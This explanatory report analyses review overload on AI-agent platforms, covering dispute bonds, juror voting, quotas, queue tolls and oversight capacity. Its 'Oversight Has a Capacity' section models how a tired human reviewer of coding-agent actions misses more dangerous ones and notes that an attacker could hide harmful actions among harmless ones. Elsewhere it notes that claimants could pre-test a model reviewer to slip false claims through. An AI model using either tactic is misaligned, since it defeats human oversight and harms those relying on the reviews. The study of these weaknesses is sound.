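Badhe's scoring encouraged such tactics. One agent learned by reinforcement, playing repeatedly and adjusting its choices to earn more points. It gained 0.20 points for each unit of burden it added to its opponent and lost 0.01 for each unit of its own cost or burden, while a further 5 points depended on the result. It could therefore take on up to 20 units itself to burden its opponent by one without losing points. The experiment shows that an agent with this goal can pursue it lawfully, but not that an agent seeking only a correct ruling would do the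 same.

The agents that caused the most trouble weren't the most successful. Badhe gave each agent a score for exploiting the rules, based on the costs, delay and settlement pressure it imposed while avoiding sanctions. An agent following simple hand-written rules scored 23 to 25 on average and won least often. GPT-4o, which wasn't trained on the game but was told it was an "adversarial litigation strategy assistant", scored 10 to 11. The reinforcement-trained agent scored about 1 and had the highest overall win rate, at 74% with settlements counted as half a win. In a separate round-robin league, though, it had an advantage only over the hand-written agent, which it had trained against.

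Badhe writes that stricter sanctions reduced exploitation, but the reported average exploitation score was 24.6 when the judge was least inclined to impose sanctions and 25.7 when the judge was most inclined. This may be because the tactics were within the rules, so penalties for breaking the rules didn't apply to them. A platform that charges only for clearly abusive requests could have the same problem. Badhe proposes shifting costs according to how much burden each side has imposed on the other, so a long run of low-cost demands would become expensive even if each one was permissible.

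The simulation is too simple to show how often this would work in practice. Badhe invented its costs and did not compare it with real cases. Its judge also never learns, whereas a human judge might lose patience at the tenth request for documents.

### Why hiring more reviewers only buys time

A platform can be overloaded by more requests, by longer ones or by both. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito expresses this as a condition for careful review:

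*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of submissions in a given period, *L* is the reviewer time that each one needs, and *C* is the time that reviewers have. In the tribunal example, *V* is 20, *L* is 3 hours and the load is 60 hours.

Naito assumes that load grows by a fixed percentage each year, while hiring adds a fixed amount of capacity. Load then overtakes capacity at some point, however much spare time the reviewers have at first. If capacity starts at *s* times the load, load grows at a yearly rate *g*, and hiring adds a fraction *a* of the original capacity each year, the crossing comes at the time *t* when

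(1 + *g*)<sup>*t*</sup> = *s*(1 + *at*).

Suppose that reviewers start with twice the time they need, the review load grows by 30% a year, and hiring adds 10% of the original capacity each year. Load overtakes capacity after about 3.9 years. Having twice as many reviewers throughout delays this to about 7.4 years. Halving load growth to 15% a year, with the original staffing, delays it longer, to about 9.9 years.

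The result depends on claims continuing to grow at the same rate. Growth might slow once most people who want AI's help with their claims have it, and total filings in the American federal courts have hardly risen so far. Review capacity could also grow by a percentage each year if automated reviewers did more of the work. Naito accepts that this would change the result but focuses on patent offices, courts and journals, where a person must answer for mistakes and so has to check what the automated reviewers approve.

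### A charge that counts pages

Naito proposes charging for the load a submission creates, without judging its content. The institution counts features such as pages, claims and references, and divides each count by the median for past submissions. It raises any result below 1 to 1, so that a short reference list can't offset a high page count, and then multiplies the results together. In the simplest version, which weights every feature equally, a patent application with twice the median number of claims, pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. An application at or below the median on every count scores 1 and faces no extra burden.

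Patent offices already charge in a similar way. The European Patent Office charges for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth. Naito notes that after the office introduced its current excess-claims fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. A language model can make that kind of adjustment in seconds. Charging for several features at once makes this harder, but Naito expects models to learn to avoid those charges too.

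A high score requires someone to wait at an office that checks identity documents, perhaps for two hours per point, so the patent application with a score of 8 would mean a 16-hour wait. Naito chose waiting time rather than a fee because a fee large enough to matter to a rich company would exclude many other people. Because the wait is tied to an identified person, an operator also can't avoid it by running a thousand copies of an agent.

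But an operator can hire people to wait. In Naito's example, a submission is worth $10,000, its score is 2 and the wage is $30 an hour. The basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter the operator. With a basic wait of two hours, the operator would pay $120 in wages. For a company, the wait is then a fee that goes to the person waiting instead of the reviewer, and that person's time is wasted, as with other ordeals.

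Naito admits that waiting would be especially hard on people with disabilities and people in remote areas or poor countries. It could also conflict with laws that guarantee prompt acceptance of applications. Naito therefore doesn't recommend the idea as it stands, and presents it only as proof that a charge can limit load without judging content, using up reviewers' time or letting money alone decide who gets through.

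The benefits are also uncertain. In a simulation with assumed growth rates, the full design, which combines the score with a limit on submissions, delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring alone. If applicants learned to defeat the score within about six years, the design did better than hiring alone in fewer than half of the runs. Even with the full design, about half of the demand in a typical run exceeded capacity by the tenth year, so the institution would still have to decide whom to turn away.

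### Caps, prices and credits

A fee sets the price of a request but leaves the number of requests uncertain. As claims become cheaper to write, a fee that kept numbers down last year may not do so this year. That strengthens the case for quotas, which limit how many requests each person can make, although they don't ensure that the best ones get through. Cheaper writing also gives operators a reason to get around quotas by opening more accounts.

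On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each person to two papers a month, an early test of a quota. It received 40,363 submissions in September, according to its *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), and 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). One month is a short test, and the total might have risen further without the cap. But a cap on each person can't stop growth that comes from more people submitting.

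This is a weakness in Naito's simulation, which assumes that a limit per submitter also stops the total from more than doubling. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of the AI-flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared before. A limit of two cases each would hardly have affected them. Quotas work best when a few heavy users cause most of the load, for example, if one operator told its agents to dispute every sale. If the load comes from thousands of new operators with one request each, a platform needs to charge for requests, limit the total or add capacity.

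Stricter limits can save reviewers' time, but they can also exclude good submissions along with bad ones. Naito reports that arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers in 2025 unless they had already passed peer review. Limits can also be challenged in court. In 2007, the US patent office adopted a rule that let applicants file only 25 claims without further justification, but it withdrew the rule in 2009 after a lawsuit.

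Review credits are an attempt to make people pay with the scarce resource itself. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design*, propose that researchers spend credits to submit papers and earn them by writing good reviews. The price would change each month:

new price = old price + *γ* × (submissions − reviews available),

where *γ* (gamma) controls how fast the price moves. If *γ* is 0.01 and 300 papers arrive when there is capacity for 250, the price rises by half a credit. First-time authors would receive some credits to start with, people returning from career breaks could get waivers, and credits would expire so that nobody could hoard them.

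A cap or a cash fee mainly limits demand for reviews, while credits also increase supply, because an author who wants to submit more has to review more. In Naito's terms, capacity could then grow along with submissions. The weak point is the quality of the reviews, since a language model can write those with almost no effort too. Farooq and Iqbal would use an AI system to check each review against the paper and have people examine a random 10% of those checks. They planned a trial at a software engineering workshop for 2026–27, with credits in only some areas of the programme, but have reported no results.

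A platform could let AI agents earn review requests by checking one another's work. This might increase capacity for routine questions, such as whether a tracking number matches an order. It would help less with disputes that need a human, because agents' checks don't give human reviewers more time. Copies of the same model can also make the same mistakes, so the platform would have to test some of the agents' reviews against cases with known answers before giving the agents credit.

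## How do bonds work in automated disputes between agents?

An optimistic dispute system accepts every claim unless someone challenges it, so reviewers see only disputed claims. Bonds are meant to keep both sides honest by making false claims and mistaken challenges cost money.

Suppose the seller in the escrow case had to claim its $428 this way:

1. The seller's agent states that the parcel reached the right address and posts a $100 bond.
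2. A challenge period begins. If nobody objects before it ends, the claim stands, and the seller receives the $428 and its bond.
3. The buyer's agent, or anyone else with permission, can object by posting a bond of its own.
4. A reviewer decides who is right. The winner gets its own bond back and takes the loser's.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a bond system, not yet built, in which an agent puts money into escrow before it starts a task and the client can challenge the finished work. Software settles the dispute if it can. Otherwise, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. If someone finds an error after the challenge period, the agent keeps its money but its reputation suffers.

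Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, built a prototype that covers the damage left over when an agent's permitted action goes wrong. For example, an agent might delete too many rows from a database, and a backup might restore only some of them. Before the agent acts, its operator posts a bond and registers a contract that fixes which data the agent may touch, which losses count and how to calculate the payout. A claim can take the optimistic route if the database provider has signed the records or anyone can check them independently. If the only evidence is the operator's own records, the claim goes to arbitration. The system excludes data leaks and irreversible transfers because nobody can limit those losses in advance.

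The prototype runs on a public blockchain test network, so nobody has real money at stake. It uses the working dispute software of UMA, a service whose token holders vote on contested facts, and a stand-in for Kleros, an online court with randomly drawn jurors. In simulated database failures, the prototype left about half as much harm uncompensated as a system with only permission checks and local recovery. An ordinary escrow service with the same payout rule did equally well. The blockchain is useful mainly when the two sides don't trust anyone to hold the money, so a trusted platform could run a bond system itself.

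### When a challenge pays

Let *b* be the claimant's bond, *γb* the challenger's bond and *c* the cost of inspecting the claim. The Greek letter *γ* (gamma) is the size of the challenger's bond relative to the claimant's. If *p* is the chance that the challenge succeeds, the challenger wins *b* with probability *p*, loses *γb* with probability 1 − *p*, and pays *c* either way. The challenge is worthwhile if

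*pb* − (1 − *p*)*γb* − *c* ≥ 0.

Dividing by *b* and solving for *p* gives the threshold in Bindschaedler and colleagues' paper:

*p* ≥ (*γ* + *c*/*b*) ÷ (1 + *γ*).

If a claim carries a $100 bond and inspecting it costs $5, a challenger that must match the bond breaks even when it is 52.5% sure the claim is false. If it posts half as much, it breaks even at about 37%. An agent that is 40% sure would lose $25 on average by challenging with a $100 bond, but would gain $5 with a $50 bond.

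Lower challenge bonds encourage agents to raise reasonable doubts more often, but they also make harassment cheaper. An agent could challenge true claims without reading them and hope that the reviewer makes a mistake.

| Challenger's bond | Chance of winning needed after a $5 inspection | Reviewer error rate at which blind challenges to true claims break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 52.5% | 50% |
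| $50 | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| $10 | 13.6% | 9.1% |

If the reviewer wrongly rejects 15% of true claims, an agent that challenges blindly earns an average of $6.50 per challenge with a $10 bond, but loses an average of $70 with a $100 bond.

Even with an accurate reviewer, a rival may be happy to lose $10 on a dispute that freezes the seller's $428 for several days. Bindschaedler and colleagues expect Kleros's rule, under which the losing side's deposit covers the winner's arbitration fee, to deter frivolous challengers, but they haven't tested this. The rule doesn't compensate the seller for the delay, so the seller is better protected if it also receives the challenger's bond and that bond is large enough to do so.

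Who receives the loser's bond also affects honest challengers. If both sides posted $100 and the platform kept half of the loser's bond, a successful challenger would win only $50, and the chance of winning needed to break even would rise from 52.5% to 70%.

The formula describes an outsider who wants only the bond. A buyer also has the purchase price at stake. If that is *v*, the threshold falls to

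*p* ≥ (*γb* + *c*) ÷ (*v* + *b* + *γb*).

With matching $100 bonds, the buyer should challenge the $428 claim if its chance of winning is above about 17%. For the $8 overcharge, the threshold is about 50%. A $10 flat fee would have made even an $8 claim that was sure to win unprofitable, but with the bonds, a buyer who is 90% sure can expect to gain $82, most of it from the seller's bond. A bond system can make it worthwhile to bring small claims that are likely to win, as loser-pays rules can in court.

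But the buyer must have $100 to spare, and honest sellers have to tie up $100 for every $8 sale. A seller with 1,000 open sales would need $100,000. Letting one bond cover many claims reduces this cost, but a single fault can produce many claims at once. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulation, a shared bond worth ten times the maximum payout covered bursts of eight failures but ran short at sixteen. Blockchain transaction fees can also act like a flat fee. The researchers estimate that an undisputed claim costs almost nothing on a cheap network but $278 on an expensive one, for a payout of at most $1,000.

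### Why few agents check claims that are usually true

The challenge threshold assumes that someone has a reason to suspect a claim. An agent with no particular suspicion has to inspect claims first and then challenge the false ones. If a share *q* of claims are false and the reviewer is always right, inspecting a claim earns *qb* on average and costs *c*, so it pays only if

*q* ≥ *c* ÷ *b*.

In the example, checking claims breaks even only if at least 5% of them are false. If only 1% are false, an agent spends $500 inspecting 100 claims and wins $100 from the one it catches, so it would do better to stop checking. But if every agent stops, false claims become safe to make. This problem is called the verifier's dilemma, because deterring false claims also reduces the incentive to look for them.

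Suppose a dishonest seller gains $428 from a false claim if nobody checks it and loses its $100 bond if someone does. Lying stops being profitable once checkers inspect about 81% of claims. But checkers have no reason to inspect any unless about 5% are false, so some dishonesty has to remain for the checking to continue. With a $1,000 bond, checkers need to inspect only 30% of claims, and checking is worthwhile if 0.5% are false. If two agents compete by inspecting every claim and only the first to challenge wins the bond, each earns half as much, so twice as many claims must be false to make checking worthwhile.

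A buyer waiting for a $428 parcel has its own reason to check whether a claim is true. The problem is worse when a false claim does a little harm to many people, like the error in the shared address directory, which costs most operators too little to be worth investigating. When Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated a system in which claimants exaggerated their losses and nobody challenged them, uncovered losses were about five times as high as in the cooperative case. Their design doesn't pay anyone to watch, and they accept that low-value claims will remain exposed until someone does.

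A platform could fill this gap by planting false claims and rewarding agents that catch them. If it planted five among every 100 claims and paid $100 for each one caught, the rewards for catching all five would total $500, the same as paying $5 for each of the 100 inspections. But the platform would pay only agents that had found a false claim, whereas an agent paid for each inspection could approve every claim without reading it.

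AI could also make checking much cheaper. If an automated inspection costs five cents instead of $5, checking is worth the money even when only one claim in 2,000 is false. But the checker still needs access to the evidence, and cheaper computing wouldn't let the buyer's agent see the ZIP code in the seller's own record.

### Appeals that cost more each time

*Accord* describes a system modelled on Kleros that draws jurors at random from people who have deposited a stake. A larger stake improves a person's chance of selection, but each juror has one vote. Jurors vote in secret and then reveal their votes. Jurors who agreed with the final ruling share the fees and some of the money taken from those who didn't. Because reviewers make mistakes, dispute systems usually allow appeals.

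The first panel normally has three jurors, and later panels have 7, 15 and 31. Whoever appeals pays one fee unit for each new juror, a refundable bond of the same size, and one more unit towards a bounty for successful appeals. In the freelancer's 2,000 USDC dispute, a unit is 5 USDC, or about $5.

| Panel | Payment to appeal | Bounty if the appeal succeeds | Net cost of a successful appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
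| Second (7 jurors) | 15 units ($75) | 2 units ($10) | $30 |
| Third (15 jurors) | 31 units ($155) | 3 units ($15) | $65 |
| Fourth (31 jurors) | 63 units ($315) | 4 units ($20) | $140 |

The net cost is calculated as if one party receives the whole bounty and gets its bond back. The payment roughly doubles with each appeal while the bounty grows by one unit, so an appeal to the fourth panel costs 63 units up front for a bounty of 4.

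Larger panels should make better decisions if jurors are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently. If each juror has a 55% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 57% of the time and a majority of 31 is right 71% of the time. If jurors are usually wrong, larger panels make worse decisions.

The price of an appeal depends on the size of the panel, not on the amount in dispute. If a losing appellant also gets its bond back, the last appeal in a $2,000 dispute is worth making if the chance of winning is above about 8%. In a $200 dispute, the chance must be above 73%, and the appellant must first put up $315. A buyer that lost before three panels and won before the fourth would put up $545 in total and get back all but $260, so it would keep only $168 of its $428.

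A poor party can even do worse with appeals than without them. Suppose each juror has a 70% chance of being right and the poorer side has the better case. The first panel rules for it 78% of the time. If its rich opponent appeals every loss and the poorer side can't afford any appeal, the poorer side has to win at all four panels. With independent votes, the chance is about 64%. If both sides could pay for appeals, the last panel would decide, and it would be right about 99% of the time.

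Tomašev and colleagues warn that expensive verification could make safety a "luxury good", and propose a minimum level of reliability for all users. In a dispute system, the platform could lend the money for a first appeal or make the losing side reimburse the winner's fees. *Accord* lists as future work a bounty that grows with each round.

A bigger bounty would also help when an attacker bribes jurors and then pays the victim not to appeal. If the victim keeps appealing, the attacker has to bribe a majority of every panel to preserve a wrong ruling, or 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 votes. It is simpler to bribe two jurors on the first panel and pay off the victim. A victim with the money and a good chance on appeal will ask for nearly the full amount in dispute, but one that can't afford to appeal may accept very little.

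Anyone may appeal in Accord, but an outsider would lose money even if the appeal succeeded, so the attacker needs to pay off only the victim. But during the challenge period, any outsider who successfully challenges a false claim wins the claimant's bond, so the claimant would have to pay off everyone who might be watching.

A private payment may satisfy the victim. But the wrong ruling stays on record, and other operators may rely on it when deciding whether to trust the seller.

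### How often people challenge claims in practice

UMA's best-known customer is Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. Someone proposes an event's outcome and posts a bond. If nobody objects, the market pays out on that outcome. Currently, a first challenge normally cancels the proposal and restarts the process, and a challenge to the next proposal can send the question to a vote of UMA's token holders. In December 2026, for example, challengers rejected two "Yes" proposals about whether bitcoin had moved from wallets linked to the currency's inventor, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

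Few proposals are challenged. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 159,447 proposals up to the end of November 2025. People challenged 1,604 of them, or 1.0%, including 253 proposals made after a restart. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) puts the rate at about 1.5%, with challenge periods of two hours to two days and votes that take 48 to 96 hours. But the number of disputes is rising. The Defiant, a news site, reported in 2026 that Polymarket had already had more than 1,150 disputed markets that year, more than in all of 2025.

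These figures show that an optimistic system can greatly reduce reviewers' work, but they don't show how many false claims get through. Nechepurenko's monthly data for September to November 2025 imply that the final answer differed from the first proposal in 85 of 54,845 settled cases on Polymarket's newest system, or about 0.15%. The count excludes some cases, so 0.15% isn't a complete reversal rate. More importantly, an unchallenged proposal automatically becomes the final answer, so the first proposal and the final answer would match almost every time even if nobody was checking.

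Polymarket also has many people with money on each answer, so someone usually has a good reason to check it. Most agent platforms would lack this advantage, because a routine delivery has only one buyer who cares about it and there may be nobody who cares about an entry in a shared directory.

In August 2025, UMA introduced a way to limit who can make proposals while still letting anyone challenge them. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) says this was meant to reduce poor and premature answers. On the version of Polymarket's system that supports such limits, people challenged about 0.26% of proposals, compared with 0.7% to 2.6% on earlier versions. The limits may have caused the lower rate, but Nechepurenko couldn't establish which rules applied to each proposal, and the questions may also have been easier. In November 2025, one account made 45% of the proposals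 on that version, while the month's 64 challenges came from 39 accounts. An agent platform could similarly let only agents with good records make claims without review, instead of demanding a larger bond from everyone.

An honest agent can also lose its bond by answering too early. In July 2025, a trader posted 40 proposals one minute after a NASCAR race, one for each driver. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute* reports that UMA rejected an accurate answer because it came before the post-race inspection had confirmed the winner. NexusFi, a trading site, describes bonds of $750 on each side. If those applied here, 40 challenged proposals would put $60,000 at stake over a $10,000 market. An agent that reports a delivery as soon as the van stops could lose its bond for the same reason, so the rules need to specify when a claim can be judged as well as what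 makes it true.

Kleros handles far fewer cases, but they are closer to the escrow dispute. It has operated since 2019 and had settled more than 1,500 disputes by March 2023, according to *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023). These disputes included disagreements over escrow payments, insurance and curated lists. The total doesn't show whether the jurors were right. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that nobody had measured Kleros's error rate, so the idea that jurors paid to agree with one another would agree on the truth was still a guess.

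### When voters have money on the outcome

UMA weights votes by tokens, so a few large holders can decide a dispute. According to The Defiant's summary, a Wall Street Journal investigation in May 2026 found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputed Polymarket markets. At least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and in about one in five disputes at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) also reports these conflicts of interest. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports that a lawsuit filed by July 2026 alleges the process is open to manipulation.

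A conflict of interest doesn't prove that a vote was wrong. In 2025, a market with more than $200 million in trading depended on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit. UMA's voters decided he had not. Traders complained of centralised power, and UMA's co-founder denied manipulation. The jacket and trousers were hard to classify. But *Accord* also cites a March 2025 case in which one holder with about a quarter of the voting power changed the result of a $7 million market.

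When a large voter has a bet on a dispute, the challenger faces a kind of reviewer error that is worse than random error because it can affect the same kinds of disputes repeatedly. Suppose voters are right 90% of the time, and all their mistakes fall in the one-fifth of disputes where a large voter has a bet. They are then right only half the time in those disputes. With matching $100 bonds and a $5 inspection, a challenger needs a 52.5% chance of success to break even, so even an agent that is certain a claim is false should not challenge it. False claims then go through in the cases where powerful voters benefit from them, while the rulings that do take place may look accurate.

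Large voters can also influence the others. UMA penalises voters who vote for the losing side, so a small voter who expects a large one to win has a reason to vote the same way, whatever the evidence.

Drawing jurors at random limits this power only while no one holds most of the stake. *Accord* calculates that someone with 40% of the stake has a 35% chance of controlling a panel of three and a 13% chance of controlling a panel of 31. With 60%, the chances are 65% and 87%, so appeals to larger panels help the attacker. A platform could require voters to stay out of disputes in which they have an interest, but it would need to know who owns each account.

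A reviewer with nothing at stake can be just as unreliable. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems for commerce between agents, examines a draft standard called ERC-8183. Under this standard, the client can choose an evaluator who posts no bond, and if the evaluator stays silent until the deadline, the client gets its money back even if the agent did the work. In tests designed to expose such failures, a contract that relied on the evaluator paid for all 12 faulty submissions and only 8 of 16 good ones. When the agent that did the work could call an automatic check instead, the contract paid for all the good submissions and none of the faulty ones. The check worked because the tasks had objective answers. A platform could use an automatic check to compare two ZIP codes and leave questions such as what counts as a suit to human panels.

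### Could language models replace the voters?

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on 259 Polymarket disputes that UMA had already resolved. The models could search the web but were told to use only information from before the decision. Each answered three times, and the researchers took the majority answer.

| Model | Agreement with UMA | Same answer all three times |
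|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. The results measure agreement with UMA's voters, which is not the same as accuracy. DeepSeek disagreed with the voters in 27 disputes, and in any that had one correct answer, either the model or the voters were wrong. A model that always agreed with the voters would also have agreed with any ruling that a conflicted voter had bought. Some later reports may also have appeared in the search results despite the instruction about dates, which would make the models look better than they were.

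Still, a model that costs a few cents and has no bets of its own could be a useful first reviewer, with a human panel for appeals. The reviewer should not be the same model that made the claim or the challenge. Consistency could also be a weakness, because if Qwen Max gives the same answer almost every time, a claimant can run its own copy beforehand and post only the false claims that the model accepts.

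Models were much worse at predicting which markets would end in a dispute. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had been disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and identified only 34% of the disputed markets. Wen and colleagues think that disputes arise mostly from later events and conflicting reports, which can't be predicted from the rules. A platform that used such predictions to decide which claims to inspect would miss most disputes, so it would do better to inspect a random sample, or wait for the evidence and check claims against it.

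## What does one more request cost an overloaded reviewer?

One more request takes up little more than reading time when a reviewer isn't busy. When the reviewer is busy, it also delays everyone behind it and may leave the reviewer too tired to notice a mistake in a later case. Little of this affects the agent that made the request. Charging the agent could make it take the delays and missed mistakes into account, and this reason for charging applies even if every request is legitimate.

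### Why a free queue gets too long

*The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (Naor, 1969) showed that people who decide for themselves whether to join a queue tend to join too often. In the model, customers arrive at random, see the queue's length, and either join or leave. The value of the service and the loss from each hour in the queue are the same for every customer.

Suppose a review takes six minutes on average and is worth $20 to an agent, and each hour in the queue costs the agent $20. An agent that finds nine others ahead of it expects to wait an hour, including its own review, so it just breaks even. Agents therefore keep joining until there are ten in the queue. That limit depends on each agent's own gain and waiting cost, not on how many others are about to arrive, even though its request will delay them.

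If eight requests arrive each hour, Naor's formula gives a best limit of four. Lowering the limit from ten to four raises the share of agents who leave without a review from 2% to 12%, but the total value of the reviews, minus the cost of waiting, rises from about $97 to about $109 an hour.

A $12 toll produces the lower limit. An agent that finds three others ahead expects to pay $12 and lose $8 by waiting, which equals its $20 gain, and an agent that finds four leaves. The platform could set the same limit by closing the queue whenever it holds four requests. *On Optimal Balking Rules and Toll Charges in the GI/M/1 Queuing Process* extends the argument for tolls to other patterns of arrival. Haviv and Oz (2015), in *Regulating an observable M/M/1 queue*, suggest further ways to control a queue without payments.

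Every review in the model has the same value, so it doesn't matter which agents leave. On a real platform, one of the 12% might have the only request that would have prevented a serious error. A toll has some advantage over a closed queue because the agents with the least to gain leave first. But as with any flat fee, those agents may have small but strong claims.

### How the cost changes with load and urgency

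Now suppose that nobody leaves the queue. Let *μ* be the number of requests the reviewer can handle in an hour and *λ* the number that arrive. If arrivals are random and review times vary in the way Naor assumed, an agent waits an average of 1 ÷ (*μ* − *λ*) hours for its ruling. Multiplying by *λ* gives the total time that all agents spend waiting. The effect of one more request on that total, minus the requester's own wait, is the delay it causes to others:

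*λ* ÷ (*μ* − *λ*)².

The table applies this to a reviewer who can handle ten requests an hour. The last column assumes that an hour's delay costs each agent $5.

| Requests arriving per hour | Average time to a ruling | Waiting that one more request adds for others | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | $1 |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 2 hours | $10 |
| 9 | 1 hour | 9 hours | $45 |
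| 9.5 | 2 hours | 38 hours | $190 |

One extra six-minute review can add hours of waiting because it delays everyone who arrives before the reviewer next clears the queue. If the flow instead rose permanently from eight to nine requests an hour, the original eight agents would each wait half an hour longer, adding four hours of waiting every hour. At ten requests an hour, the queue would keep growing.

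A fixed $10 fee is therefore about right when eight requests arrive an hour, ten times too high when five arrive, and much too low when nine arrive. The charge should rise with load, but raising it also reduces the load. If a $45 charge cut arrivals from nine to seven an hour, the cost of an extra request to others would fall to about $4, and the platform would be overcharging everyone who remained. The platform needs a charge equal to the cost an extra request imposes on others at the load that results from that charge. Publishing higher prices for busy hours in advance would help, because agents with no deadline could wait for quieter hours.

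The cost of a delay also depends on how urgent the waiting requests are. Suppose an agent with a failing server loses $100 for each hour it waits, and the five agents ahead of it lose $5 each. Moving it to the front saves it half an hour, worth $50, and costs the others $2.50 in total. If one of the agents that lose $5 an hour moved ahead of the one with the failing server, it would save itself 50 cents and cost the other agent $10. When agents have to pay for the delay they cause, the urgent agent will pay to move ahead and the other won't. *Optimal incentive-compatible priority pricing for the M/M/1 queue* (1990) derives prices of this kind for groups of users with different delay costs and service times. Under these prices, users who act in their own interest produce the arrival rates and priorities that are best for the whole system.

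But if a shared service fails, hundreds of agents may ask for help at once, and these prices will be highest when many of them have a good reason to ask. An agent with a small budget could then drop out, even if its problem is serious.

### What a busy reviewer misses

Delay is only part of the cost if a reviewer responds to a long queue by checking less. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a person who checks work produced by AI. A careful check catches more errors but keeps other tasks waiting. The reviewer should check a draft only if its chance of containing an error is above

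*θ* ÷ (*κK*),

where *θ* (theta) is the cost of delaying the queue, *κ* (kappa) measures how quickly checking finds errors, and *K* is the cost of an error that gets through. As the queue grows, *θ* rises and the reviewer lets more drafts through unchecked. The reviewer isn't being lazy or careless here, since each extra minute of checking really does cost the others more.

In one of their examples, the reviewer spends less time on each draft when risky drafts become more common. Risky drafts take longer to check, which lengthens the queue and raises the threshold for checking a draft from an 11% chance of error to 33%. A draft with a 20% chance of error no longer gets checked. By their formula, the time spent on a draft with a 40% chance of error falls from about 40 minutes to 6.

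Fatigue can have a similar effect without any such calculation. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models a guard, a program that decides which of a coding agent's actions can go ahead and which need a human's approval. Its author took 125 proposed actions, many chosen to be difficult, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and the guard escalated every action that scored at or above a chosen threshold.

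The human reviewer was simulated. The reviewer caught every dangerous action until the number of reviews exceeded a set capacity, and then became less reliable:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), but never below 0.2.

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onward.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when escalating everything |
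|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety was therefore highest when the guard escalated about two-thirds of the actions. Escalating fewer let more dangerous actions through automatically, while escalating more tired the reviewer. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding a harmful action among many harmless ones.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates fatigue, so its results aren't evidence of how tired people behave. The paper acknowledges that the peak follows from its assumption that reliability falls as reviews accumulate. The formula also has no term for rest, so accounting for breaks would change the numbers. The labels are uncertain too, because three language-model personas asked to judge the same actions agreed only moderately. The study gives a good reason to measure fatigue on a real platform, but it doesn't justify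 aiming for an escalation rate of 64%.

Even within the simulation, reducing requests improves safety only if the dropped requests are low-risk. A tired reviewer still catches a fifth of the dangerous actions, so each skipped review loses a chance to catch one. With a capacity of 25, the formula implies that a reviewer who saw all 125 actions in random order would catch about 48% of the dangerous ones, while a reviewer who saw a random 80 (64%) would catch about 41%. The guard's selection improved safety because it left out actions with low risk scores. A charge would leave out the requests that operators value least, which would help only if those were also the least dangerous.

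### Prices that nobody pays

An operator that runs all the agents can take congestion into account without charging any of them. Wang and colleagues study agents that each lack one fact needed to finish a task. In each period, an agent can search its records for the fact, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait for a human to answer its question. The human is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. A central scheduler makes every decision, aiming to minimise the combined cost of delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

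A simple scheduler might give each question a score based on its own urgency and difficulty, then send the highest-scoring one to the human. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always optimal, because the best choice depends on which other questions are waiting. Their example has three tasks:

- Task A is urgent, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer by searching.
- Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance of finding the answer.
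- Task C is the least urgent, and only the human can answer its question.

When only A and B are waiting, the human should answer A first. Once C joins them, the human should answer B first while A's agent searches, even though nothing about A or B has changed. If the search succeeds, the human can help C next.

Solving the whole problem exactly takes too long when there are many tasks, so the researchers' scheduler considers them in pairs. For each pair, it calculates how much more value is lost when the tasks share one human than when each has its own. Suppose neither agent can find its answer by searching, the human is available half the time, and the less urgent task loses one unit of value per period. That task waits two extra periods on average, so the extra loss is 2. The scheduler adds up these losses when it compares plans, so it can favor a plan in which one agent searches and leaves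 the human's time to another.

In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the scheduler's average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. It was 18% lower than under a rule that always asked about the most urgent task, and 29% lower than under one that let each agent search once before asking. Most of these savings came from planning searches and questions sensibly, since the scheduler saved only 1.1% compared with an otherwise identical one that ignored the prices. In separate simulations, the saving from prices grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48, because more agents were competing for the same person.

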